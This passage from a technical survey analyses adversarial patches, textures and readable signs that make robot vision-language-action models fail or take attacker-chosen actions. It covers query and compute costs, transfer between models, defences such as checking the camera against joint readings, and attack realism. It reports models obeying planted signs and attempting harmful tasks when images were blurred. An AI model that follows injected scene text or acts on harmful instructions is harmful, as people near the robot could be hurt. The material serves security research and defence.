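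DURA also gave the attacker some control over what the robot did. OpenVLA's actions matched the target in 25.0 per cent of steps without a patch, 67.3 per cent with the output-only patch and 82.0 per cent with the white-box patch. When the target was π0-FAST, another VLA, all trials failed with the output-only patch, compared with 20.8 per cent with an ordinary patch and 31.3 per cent with NES.

### DURA's query bill

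The default setting is K = 2,048 queries per update and 100 updates:

2,048 × 100 = 204,800 queries per patch

The 100 updates are consistent with a 200-step process that starts halfway. If DURA instead updated at all 200 steps, the total would be 409,600.

The number of policy runs may be higher, because DURA pastes each candidate patch into a batch of images, 16 in the timing tests. If one query means testing one candidate on 16 images, producing a patch takes about 3.3 million policy runs. At 42 milliseconds per forward pass, 204,800 runs would take 2.4 hours and 3.3 million would take 38 hours, though a faster GPU or efficient batching would reduce both times. On one H200 GPU, the white-box version reached a high failure rate within minutes, and the output-only version took longer.

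Fewer queries gave a weaker attack. The failure rate rose from 49 per cent at K = 128 (12,800 queries in total) to 100 per cent at K = 2,048 (204,800 queries). By the alignment formula, 16 times as many queries improve the direction at most fourfold. Under the NES attack, the failure rate stayed between about 40 and 48 per cent throughout.

NES probably did so badly partly because OpenVLA picks its actions from bins, and a small change to the pixels often leaves the bin, and therefore the loss, exactly the same. DURA's noise can change the whole picture, which makes a different action more likely. The number of pixels alone probably does not explain the NES result. A patch covering 5 per cent of a 224-pixel image has about 7,500 colour values, and 1,024 pairs of queries would give an alignment of about 0.35, which should be enough for steady progress if the loss changed smoothly. The formula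 assumes a smooth loss, so it overestimates how well small steps work against a policy that uses bins.

The physical test used a Franka arm, a single fixed camera and the task of placing a slice of bread in a basket. Without the patch, the arm completed the task. It froze when the researchers put the printed patch in view, resumed when they took it away, and froze again when they put it back. This on-and-off pattern is good evidence that the patch caused the behaviour in that demonstration. Another patch made the arm wrongly move forward. The study does not report a failure rate over repeated physical trials, or whether the printed patches came from the white-box or the output-only version of the attack.

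### Search without estimating a gradient

An attacker can also use an evolution strategy, which tests a group of candidate attacks, keeps the best and generates new ones near them. *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) compared three such methods on image classifiers. All three fooled the classifiers easily in most cases, but some needed fewer queries and succeeded more often in harder settings.

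One widely used method, CMA-ES, draws its candidates from a normal distribution. After each round, it moves the distribution's centre to a weighted average of the best candidates and stretches the distribution along combinations of changes that have worked well. *BadWorld* (2026) attacks world models, which predict future camera images. It uses CMA-ES to search for harmful camera movements because exact gradients through many predicted images would take too much computation. CMA-ES suits short lists of numbers better than large textures. For a texture with 12,288 colour values, the covariance matrix, which describes the distribution's shape, would have about 75 million separate entries.

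*AdvNav*, by Li, Jiang and colleagues, uses haze-like noise with only a few settings to search. An attack takes about 68 complete routes per instruction on average, with a limit of 200. In tests on a sample of instructions, *AdvNav* made the HAMT agent fail on 47.87 per cent of those it normally completed. With the same kind of noise, NES reached 39.33 per cent, while a Bayesian search and a method that tests one direction at a time reached only 19 to 20 per cent. Pure random search reached 23.40 per cent, so a search method can do worse than guessing even when the search space is small.

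### Attacks that run the whole task

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues attacked two VLAs, π0 and RDT, with a patterned sphere of 3 cm radius. They estimated each gradient from a single random direction, moving every value in the pattern up or down by the same amount. The pattern has 128 by 128 texels, or 49,152 values, so each estimate has an alignment of about 0.0045 with the true gradient. But they used one pattern for both models and 13 tasks, with 500 updates for each model-task pair, or up to 13,000 in total. If the gradient had stayed the same, the combined direction would have had an alignment of about 0.46, so many poor steps can add up to a good one as long as each is small.

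On uncluttered simulated tables, the sphere lowered the success rate by 32.3 percentage points for RDT and 39.9 for π0. The researchers then printed the sphere and tested it on a real two-armed robot with five tasks. Success fell from 43.2 to 17.6 per cent for RDT and from 60.2 to 28.4 per cent for π0. The comparison scenes contained no sphere, so some of the failures may come from the presence of an unfamiliar object, as with the ordinary patch in DURA's tests.

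*DMT-Attack* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also searched with a diffusion model, but tested each candidate by running the complete task. The textures could pass for an ordinary tablecloth. A small network uses 128 values to choose a latent of 16,384 values, which the diffusion model turns into a texture of 786,432 values. The network first learns from textures that did well in 200 earlier trials, then proposes new ones and learns from the results. The attacker also sees which parts of the image the policy attends to, so the attack is grey-box.

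In simulation, across π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, the chosen textures caused failures in 57.9 per cent of the tasks that the robot had completed with a plain-coloured surface, compared with 19.7 per cent for random natural textures. The failure rate with the chosen textures was 70.2 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT and 45.6 per cent for π0.5. All the textures occupied the same corner of the image, so these figures do not show how well a real tablecloth would work from different angles.

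The trained network ruined 51.2 per cent of tasks after three rounds. Evolution strategies ruined fewer even after 30 rounds, with 31.7 per cent when searching the 128 values and 33.8 per cent when searching all 16,384, so the smaller number of values does not explain the network's advantage. Those three rounds do not include the 200 earlier trials, which mattered most in short searches. In a smaller test, three rounds ruined 33.3 per cent of tasks with the earlier trials and none without them. After 24 rounds, the figures were 37.0 per cent with them and 29.6 per cent without.

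The query counts of these attacks are hard to compare directly, because a query ranges from one image to a complete task.

| Attack | What the attacker adjusts | One query | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Image of 7,056 values | One image | About 1,200 to 5,900 per frame; 14,112 with full finite differences |
| DURA | Latent of a patch | One candidate patch | 204,800 per patch |
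| Yang, Liu and colleagues | Sphere texture of 49,152 values | One complete task | Up to 26,000 with the sphere, plus 13,000 without it |
| *AdvNav* | A few settings of a noise pattern | One complete route | About 68 per instruction |
| Xia and colleagues | 128 values that select a texture | One complete task | 200 earlier trials, then about four candidates per round for up to 30 rounds |

At 30 seconds per trial, the 26,000 runs with the sphere would take nine days on a physical robot. The 68 routes of an average *AdvNav* attack would take 34 minutes, but each attack produces noise for only one instruction. If Xia and colleagues tested each candidate once, their search would take about 320 trials, which is 2.7 hours plus the time to change the tablecloth. An attacker with a simulator and a copy of the policy's software could run any of these searches without touching the robot.

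The attacks on the robot's instructions in *SABER* also learn from complete trials.

### How much each answer reveals

The number of queries depends as much on what the attacker can measure as on the size of the texture. Suppose a small change in colour raises a robot's failure rate from 50 to 51 per cent. If the attacker sees only success or failure, they need about 20,000 trials of each texture to tell this difference from chance with reasonable confidence. An attacker who can measure how far the gripper moved off course might detect the effect in far fewer trials.

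Random variation also limits how small a step the attacker can test. In the earlier example, the loss changed by 0.04 when the attacker moved a colour value from 0.49 to 0.51, which gives a gradient of 2. If repeated trials of the same texture differ by up to 0.05 in either direction, that estimate can be wrong by 0.05 / 0.01 = 5. With a step of 0.1, the error from noise shrinks to 0.5, but the estimate misses more of the loss's curvature between the two tested values. In a simulator, the attacker can often remove much of this variation by restarting from exactly the same state, but a physical robot never repeats a trial exactly.

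Attacks on classifiers need far more queries when the attacker sees less of the model's output. In the study by Ilyas and colleagues that introduced NES attacks, forcing a chosen wrong label took a median of 11,550 queries when the attacker saw every label's score, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and 2.7 million with only the top label.

The robot attacks show a similar pattern. Yang, Liu and colleagues reduced RDT's success on uncluttered tables by 14.8 percentage points when they optimised their sphere using only success or failure, and by 32.3 points when they also measured how far and how jerkily the arm moved. In *AdvNav*, using a score for the whole route made 30.85 per cent of normally successful instructions fail, compared with 45.74 per cent for a score based on the probability of each possible move. Using both scores gave 47.87 per cent, but these percentages fit a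 sample of 94 instructions, so the last improvement amounts to two more failures.

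## Can an attack built on one model work on another?

Chen and colleagues' textures transferred much better to models closely related to the surrogate than to a different family of models. How well an attack transfers therefore depends on what the surrogate and the target have in common.

### What different robots share

A VLA's visual encoder turns each small square of the camera image into a list of numbers, called features. According to Li, Yin and colleagues, most VLAs use an encoder, such as CLIP or SigLIP, that was already trained on large collections of captioned images. Developers typically freeze it or adjust it only slightly, so robots from different companies may process images with almost the same network.

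Lu and colleagues measured this similarity by predicting a victim's features from the surrogate's with a linear formula, which explained about 65 per cent of the variation. Suppose the victim's features equal the surrogate's features multiplied by a matrix A, plus a remainder. If a patch shifts the surrogate's features by Δz, the victim's features shift by at least

σ · ‖Δz‖ − ε

where σ is the smallest factor by which A can scale a shift, and ε is the most that the remainder can change. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 2, a shift of 10 in the surrogate produces a shift of at least 3 in the victim, but a shift of 4 guarantees nothing. A formula that leaves a third of the variation unexplained may have a large ε, so the inequality shows why transfer is possible without guaranteeing it.

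Models also share training data, and most recordings of robots show the robot's own arm. Wang, Han and colleagues suspected that OpenVLA relies on the arm's appearance. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, suggest that this reliance arises in the visual encoder. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, tested the idea without gradients by adding a second robot arm to the camera image. OpenVLA's average success rate in LIBERO fell from 68 to 4 per cent, and π0's from 92 to 45 per cent.

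The closest link between an attacker's model and its target is a shared starting checkpoint (a saved set of weights). Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRAP* that training a VLA from scratch is expensive, so developers commonly download a public checkpoint and fine-tune it on private data. An attacker can download the same checkpoint. For image classifiers, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found that attacks built only on the public checkpoint were generally more effective than attacks that used limited knowledge of the fine-tuned model.

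Xu, Koh and colleagues ran a similar test on VLAs with their embedding disruption patch attack (EDPA), which needs the encoders' weights but not those of the language model or the action decoder. EDPA pushes the features of the patched image away from those of the clean image and disrupts the match between the image and the instruction. The table gives the average task failure rate (%) across the four LIBERO suites.

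| Victim | No patch | Random noise | Patch built on the base model | Patch built on the victim's own encoders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA | 25.3 | 46.7 | 75.1 | 100.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 | 14.3 | 29.8 | 64.8 |
| π0 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 46.1 |

An attack built on OpenVLA's base model had two thirds of the white-box effect, so keeping a robot's fine-tuned weights secret gave fairly little protection. The attack on π0 transferred poorly, and a patch built on its base model caused only 4.5 percentage points more failures than random noise.

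### UPA-RFAS: changing what the encoder reports

Patches that maximise errors in a model's actions, such as UADA, depend on how that model represents actions. Lu and colleagues instead attack the features, which differ less between models. Their method, UPA-RFAS, produces one patch for all tasks and instructions by maximising

J = L₁ + λ₁ L_con + λ₂ L_PAD + λ₃ L_PSM

where the λs are weights. L₁ is the total change in the features when the patch appears. L_con rewards a change in their direction: it grows when the patched image's features resemble those of the clean image less than they resemble those of other images.

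L_PAD acts on attention, the mechanism in a language model that determines how much each word draws on each part of the image. The loss selects the 30 per cent of words that normally attend most to the image and trains the patch to draw their attention. L_PSM moves the patch's features towards common command words, such as "pick up" and "left", and away from the current instruction.

Before updating the patch, the program adds a faint change to the whole image, at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, that makes the patch less effective. It then optimises the patch on these altered images while moving, slanting and rotating it at random. The program adds the faint change to imitate a surrogate trained to resist attacks, because patterns that fool such models tend to transfer better to other models.

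Lu and colleagues used one surrogate at a time. It was an OpenVLA fine-tuned on the Long suite of LIBERO in the "simulated" setting, and OpenVLA with recordings of real robots in the "physical" setting, which was also tested in simulation. The patch covered 5 per cent of the image, and the baselines were six versions of the attacks by Wang, Han and colleagues. The table gives the average task failure rate, in per cent, for UPA-RFAS and the best baseline in each setting.

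| Victim | No patch | Best baseline, simulated | UPA-RFAS, simulated | Best baseline, physical | UPA-RFAS, physical |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA | 23.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 1.8 | 58.8 | 94.3 | 35.0 | 59.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 3.0 | 39.3 | 56.5 | 15.5 | 38.5 |
| π0 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 11.0 | 16.5 |

UPA-RFAS was slightly weaker than the best baseline on OpenVLA itself but much stronger on both kinds of OpenVLA-OFT. It had little effect on π0. Each average comes from 400 trials, so its 2.5-percentage-point lead over the best baseline in the simulated setting is a difference of ten trials and could be due to chance. The transfer tests didn't include a random-noise patch, which alone caused some failures in the EDPA tests.

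Most of the method's strength comes from the two feature losses. In the physical setting, with one OpenVLA-OFT model per suite, removing both cut the failure rate from 38.5 to 14.3 per cent, and removing only L_con cut it to 29.3 per cent. Removing the attention loss, the word loss or the hardening step lowered the rate by at most two points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Using only verbs as the command words lowered it to 28.8 per cent, and using only directions lowered it to 25.0 per cent. Both drops are larger than the drop from removing the word loss. The choice of words may matter a great deal, or results may vary from one optimisation to the next.

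Patch size mattered more than any of these refinements. The failure rate rose from 20.3 per cent with a patch covering 3 per cent of the image to 79.3 per cent with one covering 10 per cent.

Lu and colleagues also put a printed patch in front of a real robot and ran three tasks a few times each. The robot failed every time, wherever they placed the patch. This is encouraging for an attacker, but the trials were too few to estimate a failure rate.

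### Success falls with distance

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, design their patch to resemble a robot arm. They argue that a VLA has to locate its own arm in the image before planning a movement, so a patch that passes for the arm gives the plan a false starting point. One loss suppresses the features of the real arm. Another pulls the patch's features towards those of the arm, with the target alternating between recorded images of the arm and words such as "robot" and "claw". Without the first loss, the attack was hardly better than older ones, apparently because the model could still locate the real arm.

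The attacker needs the weights of one surrogate, here the OpenVLA fine-tuned for the Spatial suite. On the versions of OpenVLA for the other three suites, the patch raised the average failure rate from 28.7 to 99.9 per cent. On UniVLA, which learned a different representation of actions from video, it raised the rate from 5.1 to 73.6 per cent. On CronusVLA, which uses several frames and outputs continuous movements, it raised the rate only from 8.3 to 21.1 per cent. The strongest older attack, a version of UADA, reached 96.2, 18.4 and 12.7 per cent on the same three groups. The patch's reported average of 61.6 per cent across all the victims obscures the steep decline from the first group to the third.

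Distance from the surrogate may not be the only reason for the decline. Patches built on UniVLA also made CronusVLA fail in only 14 to 19 per cent of trials, so CronusVLA may resist patches in general. Fu and colleagues did not test this by building a patch on CronusVLA itself. π0 may also resist patches. When Wang, Li and Xu optimised UPA-RFAS patches for π0, its success rate fell only from 92 to 76 per cent, although VLA-Hijack patches lowered it to 21 per cent.

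Comparisons between the papers are also unreliable, because the same older attack performs very differently in each. Lu and colleagues report that UADA patches built on recordings of real robots made the LIBERO versions of OpenVLA fail every trial. When Fu and colleagues reran the attack, such patches made only about 36 per cent of trials fail, barely more than random noise did. Lu and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds of optimisation, compared with 500 for Fu and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference.

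Transfer becomes harder when the attacker wants a particular outcome. TRAP attacks VLAs that output a plan, such as a box around the object to grasp or a path for the gripper, before they act. The attacker optimises a patch so that the plan fits a different task, for example picking up a knife when the user asked for a carrot. When the attacker had the victim's weights, the robot completed the attacker's task in 48.1 per cent of simulated trials for MolmoAct, 33.7 per cent for InstructVLA and 75.8 per cent for GraspVLA. A printed tablecloth made a real robot running GraspVLA pick up the knife in 19 of 50 trials.

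Huang and colleagues then transferred patches between closely related models. Success fell from 48.1 to 18.4 per cent between two checkpoints of MolmoAct, and from 33.1 to 9.2 per cent between versions of InstructVLA with and without the robot's joint positions as an input. Even these small differences between models eliminated more than 60 per cent of the successes. The MolmoAct test transferred patches from a fine-tuned model to the public one, which is the less realistic direction because a real attacker would usually start with the public model.

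All of these attacks need some model's weights. UPA-RFAS and VLA-Hijack use a surrogate VLA, and TRAP uses the victim or a close relative. EDPA needs only the weights of encoders, and Pang and colleagues need only those of the vision-language model behind the VLA.

A transfer attacker also still has to pay for the gradients. UPA-RFAS updates the patch 50 times in each of 2,000 rounds, with two images per update:

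2,000 × 50 × 2 = 200,000 images

At the earlier estimate of 84 milliseconds per image, this takes about 4.7 hours. The hardening step adds 32,000 passes through the encoder, each of which takes less compute. EDPA processes 800,000 images, but its gradients pass only through the encoders, which are much smaller than the language model.

Making a patch transfer can take far more computation than fooling the surrogate. VLA-Hijack made its surrogate fail in every trial within 30 rounds, or 6,000 images. The patch's effect on other models kept growing over 500 rounds, or 100,000 images.

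### Checking the camera against the joints

A patch can mislead the policy about where the arm is, but it can't change the readings from the sensors in the arm's joints. Wang, Li and Xu use these readings to detect attacks. Their program uses the joint angles, the manufacturer's 3D model of the arm and the camera's known position to calculate where the wrist and gripper should appear in the image. It then marks the squares of the image that should contain them.

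The program then finds where the encoder's features look like a robot. From 1,000 clean images per suite, it learns the typical features of robot squares and background squares. For each square of a new image, it compares the distances to the two groups and converts the result into a weight wₖ. The weights add up to 1 and are largest where the features look most like a robot. The inconsistency score is

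D = √( Σ wₖ · dₖ² )

where dₖ is the distance from square k to the nearest square where the robot should be. If all the weight lies on the expected squares, the score is zero. If a patch eight squares away attracts 60 per cent of the weight, the score is √(0.6 × 64) = 6.2.

When the score exceeds a threshold, the program uses the score's gradient to find the squares that contribute most to it. It hides these squares from the encoder one at a time, skipping any in the area where the robot should be, until the score falls below the threshold or the program reaches a limit.

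The researchers set the threshold using random noise patches, without any examples of attacks. On average, the detector flagged 97.8 per cent of attacked images for OpenVLA and 93.8 per cent for π0, with false alarms on 1.7 and 0.9 per cent of clean images. Deep kNN, an older detector that looks for unusual features, did nearly as well on OpenVLA patches and slightly better on π0 patches. Deep kNN did much worse when the attack was a natural-looking picture of a second arm.

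The defence restored most of the lost performance. The table gives average task success rates in per cent.

| Attack | OpenVLA, no defence | OpenVLA, defence | π0, no defence | π0, defence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 68 | 68 | 92 | 92 |
| UPA-RFAS | 0 | 63 | 76 | 92 |
| EDPA | 0 | 62 | 82 | 92 |
| VLA-Hijack | 2 | 62 | 21 | 89 |
| Second arm | 4 | 60 | 45 | 83 |

Controlling a real robot arm, OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with the patch and the defence. The patch came from one of the older attacks that target OpenVLA's actions, so these trials did not test the newer transfer attacks on a real robot.

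The defence needs no retraining, but it needs an accurately calibrated camera. A camera knocked out of position by a few degrees can set off the alarm, which is useful as a warning but would interrupt the robot's work. Wang, Li and Xu call the method lightweight but don't give its running time. Detection should take little computation because it reuses features the policy computes anyway. Responding to an alarm takes more, because the defence must compute gradients for 16 noisy copies of the image and then rerun the encoder after hiding each square. A patch that stays in view could trigger this work at every step.

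The researchers also tested attackers who know about the defence. One version of UADA tried to preserve the robot's features, and another included the inconsistency score in its loss. In both cases, the defence caught the patch when the attacker put little weight on avoiding detection. With more weight on avoiding detection, the patch did little more harm than random noise.

This is good evidence against those two attacks, but both tests used only OpenVLA and the Spatial suite. The researchers did not adapt VLA-Hijack or UPA-RFAS in the same way. They also acknowledge that an attack could change how the policy perceives an object without disturbing its view of the robot. A repainted mug or a patch like TRAP's might do this. A patch stuck to the gripper is also untested. It would lie where the robot should appear, so it would add nothing to the score and the program would never hide it.

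For robots that write out plans, Huang and colleagues propose a different check, which compares the plan with the user's instruction. It rejected 87 to 93 per cent of TRAP attacks, but also 13 to 23 per cent of normal plans.

### What secret weights protect

Withholding the weights protects most against an attacker who wants a particular action, as the sharp drops in attack success in the TRAP transfer tests suggest. It protects much less against someone who only wants the robot to fail and has a closely related model. Tests on different versions of OpenVLA suggest that the fine-tuning data also matter. Patches transferred almost perfectly between versions fine-tuned on similar simulated tasks, but less well from the base model. An attacker who can imitate a company's private data could therefore fine-tune a better surrogate.

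Keeping the base model's name secret adds little protection if there are only a few plausible candidates. At $1 per GPU-hour, a UPA-RFAS patch costs about $5, so an attacker could make one for each of ten public models for about $50. Finding out which patch works is harder, because each test requires access to the robot and might alert its owner.

A developer can also make the public checkpoint a worse surrogate by changing the encoder. Xu, Koh and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's encoder to produce nearly the same features with and without a patch. The average failure rate under the EDPA attack fell from 100 to 66 per cent, while failures without a patch rose by less than two percentage points. Keeping the weights secret does not stop an attack that uses a picture of a second robot arm, because that attack doesn't require them.

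The simulated tests attacked only published models. These patches have not been tested on a VLA built from the start with a private encoder and private robot data.

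## How realistic are these attacks against robots in use?

In most published tests, researchers attacked a robot they controlled. They knew which model it ran, had set up its camera, and put the altered object on the table themselves. An outsider would have to get the same information and access without the owner's help. More computation can make up for only some of what an outsider lacks.

### What an outsider needs

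| Requirement | What more computation can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's model or a close relative | Prepare patterns for several public models, or search by queries on a copy | Reveal which model the robot runs |
| Knowledge of the place and the camera | Make one pattern work across many views and lights | Find out where the robot will go |
| A chance to put the object there | Nothing | Get the object past the owner and keep it in place |
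| A pattern that survives printing, light and movement | Include these effects in the optimisation | Confirm that the printed object works |

An outsider can often make a good guess at which model a robot uses. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, a Taiwanese news article from June 2026, reports a claim by the head of VicOne, which sells security for cars and robots, that robot makers widely use open models whose architecture and training methods are often public. VicOne gains if customers think the risk is large, but the claim fits the common practice of fine-tuning a public checkpoint.

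Attacks that need only a robot's outputs also assume considerable access. The output-only attacker in *Hidden in Plain Sight* queries the robot's policy in a way that a visitor standing next to the robot cannot, because doing so requires a copy of the policy or an account with the company that hosts it.

Optimising an attack over several images can remove much of the need to know the robot's exact view. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) measured this in *CHAI*, using written signs instead of textures. The signs were meant to make GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, choose the wrong rooftop for a drone's emergency landing. Signs optimised for a single image succeeded 84 per cent of the time on that image but only 48 per cent on new scenes. Signs optimised over several images succeeded 73 per cent of the time on those images and 71 per cent on new scenes. The new scenes still showed two rooftops,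 so the attacker had to know what kind of place the drone would see.

However much computation attackers have, they still need to place an object in front of the robot. In a private home, that takes an invitation or a gift that the owner will keep. Public places are easier, because anyone who can hang a poster there can put it in the camera's view. iThome describes patrol robots for hospitals, exhibition halls, campuses and airports, and a medical robot that already works in the corridors of a care centre. A robot arm in a locked factory is much harder to reach, and the most effective textures in the arm experiments were on the objects the arm handled. The owner can also end an attack by removing the object. In DURA's demonstration, the arm resumed its work after the object was removed.

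Tests on real robots do not always include the effects of printing and lighting. *PASA-KV* (2026) attacked a six-jointed arm controlled by FastWAM, a policy that also learns to predict future images. A single patch reduced success to 0 out of 10 trials on each of three tasks. But the researchers inserted the patch digitally into the images from the arm's head camera, so printing, lighting and viewing angle could not weaken it. An outsider would have to break into the robot's software to do the same, and might then be able to command the motors directly. In earlier trials, printed patches and textures made real arms fail much less consistently.

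Published failure rates assume that the attacker has already met every requirement. Suppose there is an even chance that the robot runs the model the attacker prepared for, and that the object is in view in half of all runs. Suppose also that the texture then ruins 67 per cent of tasks, about the rate that Chen and colleagues measured on a real arm. The chance that the attack ruins any one run is

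0.5 × 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.17

Over ten runs, the chance that it ruins at least one is

0.5 × (1 − 0.665¹⁰) = 0.49

where 0.665 is the chance that a run survives if the attacker guessed the right model. Repeated runs make up for bad luck with the view, but not for a wrong guess about the model. An attacker who needs the robot to fail at one particular moment therefore has a much harder task than one who can leave an object in place for a week.

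### Computer time, site visits and robot trials

GPU time is probably the easiest of these resources to obtain. The navigation textures took 40 to 90 minutes each on one GPU, and a texture for a robot arm may take about ten hours. The attacker can leave the program running unattended on a rented machine and stop or restart it at any time.

An attacker has to visit the site to scan it, and perhaps return after the owner moves the furniture or changes the lamps. A person with a camera attracts little attention in a hotel lobby but would stand out in a warehouse or a stranger's kitchen. Optimising the pattern over a wider range of scenes reduces the need for a scan but makes the pattern more conspicuous.

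Trials on a real robot take the most work. Telling a texture that ruins 67 per cent of tasks from one that ruins 50 per cent takes about 130 trials of each, by the usual statistical standards. If a trial lasts 30 seconds and someone needs another minute to reset the table, the comparison takes

260 × 1.5 / 60 = 6.5 hours

of work beside the robot. The attacker also needs a robot of the same type, with the same camera and software. The head of VicOne makes a similar point from the defender's side: testing a robot physically costs a great deal, so his company does much of its testing in simulation.

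An attacker can skip the trials and leave the object where the robot will find it. This saves the cost of a robot, but the attacker can't be sure the attack will work. That uncertainty matters little to a vandal who would be content with an occasional failure, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants a robot to pick up one particular thing.

### A worst-case test or a practical threat?

NIST views white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against a worst-case adversary. A developer cannot know what future attackers will find out, so it makes sense to test against one who knows everything. If the robot still works, attackers with less knowledge should also fail, provided that the defence does more than hide the gradients. If the robot fails, the developer has found a weakness but has learned little about how often anyone will exploit it. On this view, a failure rate of 88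 per cent in simulation does not predict how often robots in use will fail because of attacks.

Burbano and colleagues go further and argue that patches are often impractical against robots whose models reason in words before acting. They optimised a white-box patch against LLaVA-1.6, an open vision-language model, in the rooftop task. The model chose the attacker's rooftop 10 per cent of the time when the patch covered 5.5 per cent of the image, and 40 per cent of the time when it covered 64 per cent, but nobody could hide a patch that large.

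This is weak evidence about patches in general. The researchers tested one model on one task, as a baseline for their own method. The patch also had to force one chosen answer after a chain of reasoning, which the optimisation did not take into account. Patches of about the same size made OpenVLA fail almost every simulated task. The difference suggests that results from policies that turn images straight into movements may not apply to robots that first write out a plan. TRAP, which optimised its patches against the plan, did considerably better than 10 per cent.

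The argument that white-box attacks are a practical threat rests on open checkpoints and cheap computing. An attacker can download a model closely related to the robot's and prepare an adversarial pattern without alerting the owner. The transfer results support this argument for attackers who only want the robot to fail, but give much weaker support for attackers who want it to take a specific action.

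GPU time was never the main obstacle to these attacks, so cheap computing is weaker evidence that they are realistic than its supporters suggest. How realistic an attack is depends more on the individual robot. A white-box result may come fairly close to what an outsider could achieve against a robot that runs a lightly fine-tuned public model in a public corridor, but it is only a stress test for one that runs a private model behind a locked door. A better test would have an outside team attack a commercial robot in its normal workplace, with no help from the maker or the owner. The white-box trials on real robot arms did not do this, because the researchers had set up the robots themselves.

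### Signs that a model can read

An attacker can exploit a robot's model without gradients if the model can read, because it may treat words on a poster as part of its instructions. UC Santa Cruz (2026) describes *CHAI*, which its researchers led, as the first academic study of such attacks on embodied systems.

The method searches for an effective sign using only the model's answers. In the rooftop task, it chose among ten phrases and adjusted six numbers that set the colours of the letters and the background. The spherical texture of Yang, Liu and colleagues had 49,152 values to adjust. The table shows the percentage of images not used in the search for which each model gave the attacker's chosen answer. InternVL is a smaller model with public weights.

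| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Choose a rooftop for a drone | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Recognise a police car from the air | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Choose a driving action | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even when no sign was present, so the raw success rates greatly overstate the signs' effect on it. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it reads text better. If so, a more capable model can be more vulnerable to this attack.

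The researchers also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic vehicle while another vehicle blocked its way. GPT-4o chose the attacker's command for 88 per cent of the images when the sign was on the other vehicle and 93 per cent when it stood to the side, compared with 4 per cent without a sign. For InternVL, the figures were 54 and 42 per cent, compared with 17 per cent without a sign. These figures count the commands the models chose when shown photographs, rather than actual collisions. A simulated drone flight tested the full loop of seeing and moving. The drone landed on the unsafe roof in 92 per cent of runs with the sign in place and always chose the safe roof without it.

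A sign's wording mattered more than its colours. For GPT-4o in the rooftop task, well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 25.5 per cent of the time, while poor words in optimised colours succeeded 6.3 per cent. Combining good words with optimised colours raised the rate to 72.8 per cent. Optimising signs with a model's gradients brought no significant gain. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore offers little protection against signs, although it can help against patches and textures.

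Unoptimised signs are less reliable. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put 20 printed notes on a table where a robot arm was to sort fruit and vegetables. They photographed each scene from above and asked three models for a plan. Across 5,670 trials, including some with a harmless note for comparison, the attack success rates were 27.0 per cent for GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent for Qwen3-VL-32B, the only one of the three with public weights. The arm never moved, so the results measure planning only.

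Samarakoon and colleagues also tested three simple defences: a standing instruction to ignore text in the scene, a second check of the plan against the original command, and a filter that masks text in the image. All three substantially reduced the attacks' success, but they may also stop a robot from reading labels it needs. Burbano and colleagues raise the same problem for vehicles, which have to respond to signs held by unfamiliar road workers. Ignoring text is therefore riskier for a car than for a robot that sorts fruit.

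Two demonstrations in 2026 tested such attacks on robot dogs instead of photographs. In the one iThome describes, VicOne had trained a VLA to make a friendly gesture when shown one picture and strike a boxing pose when shown another. When a researcher put a printed leaflet in front of the friendly picture, the dog switched to boxing. This shows that text can also affect a model that outputs actions. But VicOne had trained the model itself, the robot chose between prepared gestures, and the article doesn't report the number of trials.

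In the other demonstration, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 influenced a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, using only its built-in camera and microphone. According to Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, the dog ran on Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, and spoken or visual instructions made it behave aggressively towards people. The team did not need stolen passwords or altered firmware. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but the news report gives no success rate.

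A sign takes far less work to design than a texture and depends less on the details of one model. The main drawback for the attacker is that people can also read the command on the sign and may take it down, whereas they may mistake a strange pattern on a mug for decoration.

### Distorted camera images

Robots can also make dangerous decisions when the camera image is merely poor. *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026) reports the results of the RoboSpoof test from November 2026. In this test, Robocurve, a company that tests robots on physical tasks, gave five closed models control of a real robot with two arms and three cameras. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

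Each model received five instructions that it should have refused because of what the cameras showed, such as one that would have harmed a doll standing in for a baby. The models attempted the task in 81 of 300 trials (27 per cent) with clear images and in 263 of 300 (88 per cent) when Robocurve blurred every image. Blurring was almost as effective as deliberately deceiving the models by replacing the dangerous objects in the images with harmless ones, which led them to attempt the task in 291 of 300 trials (97 per cent).

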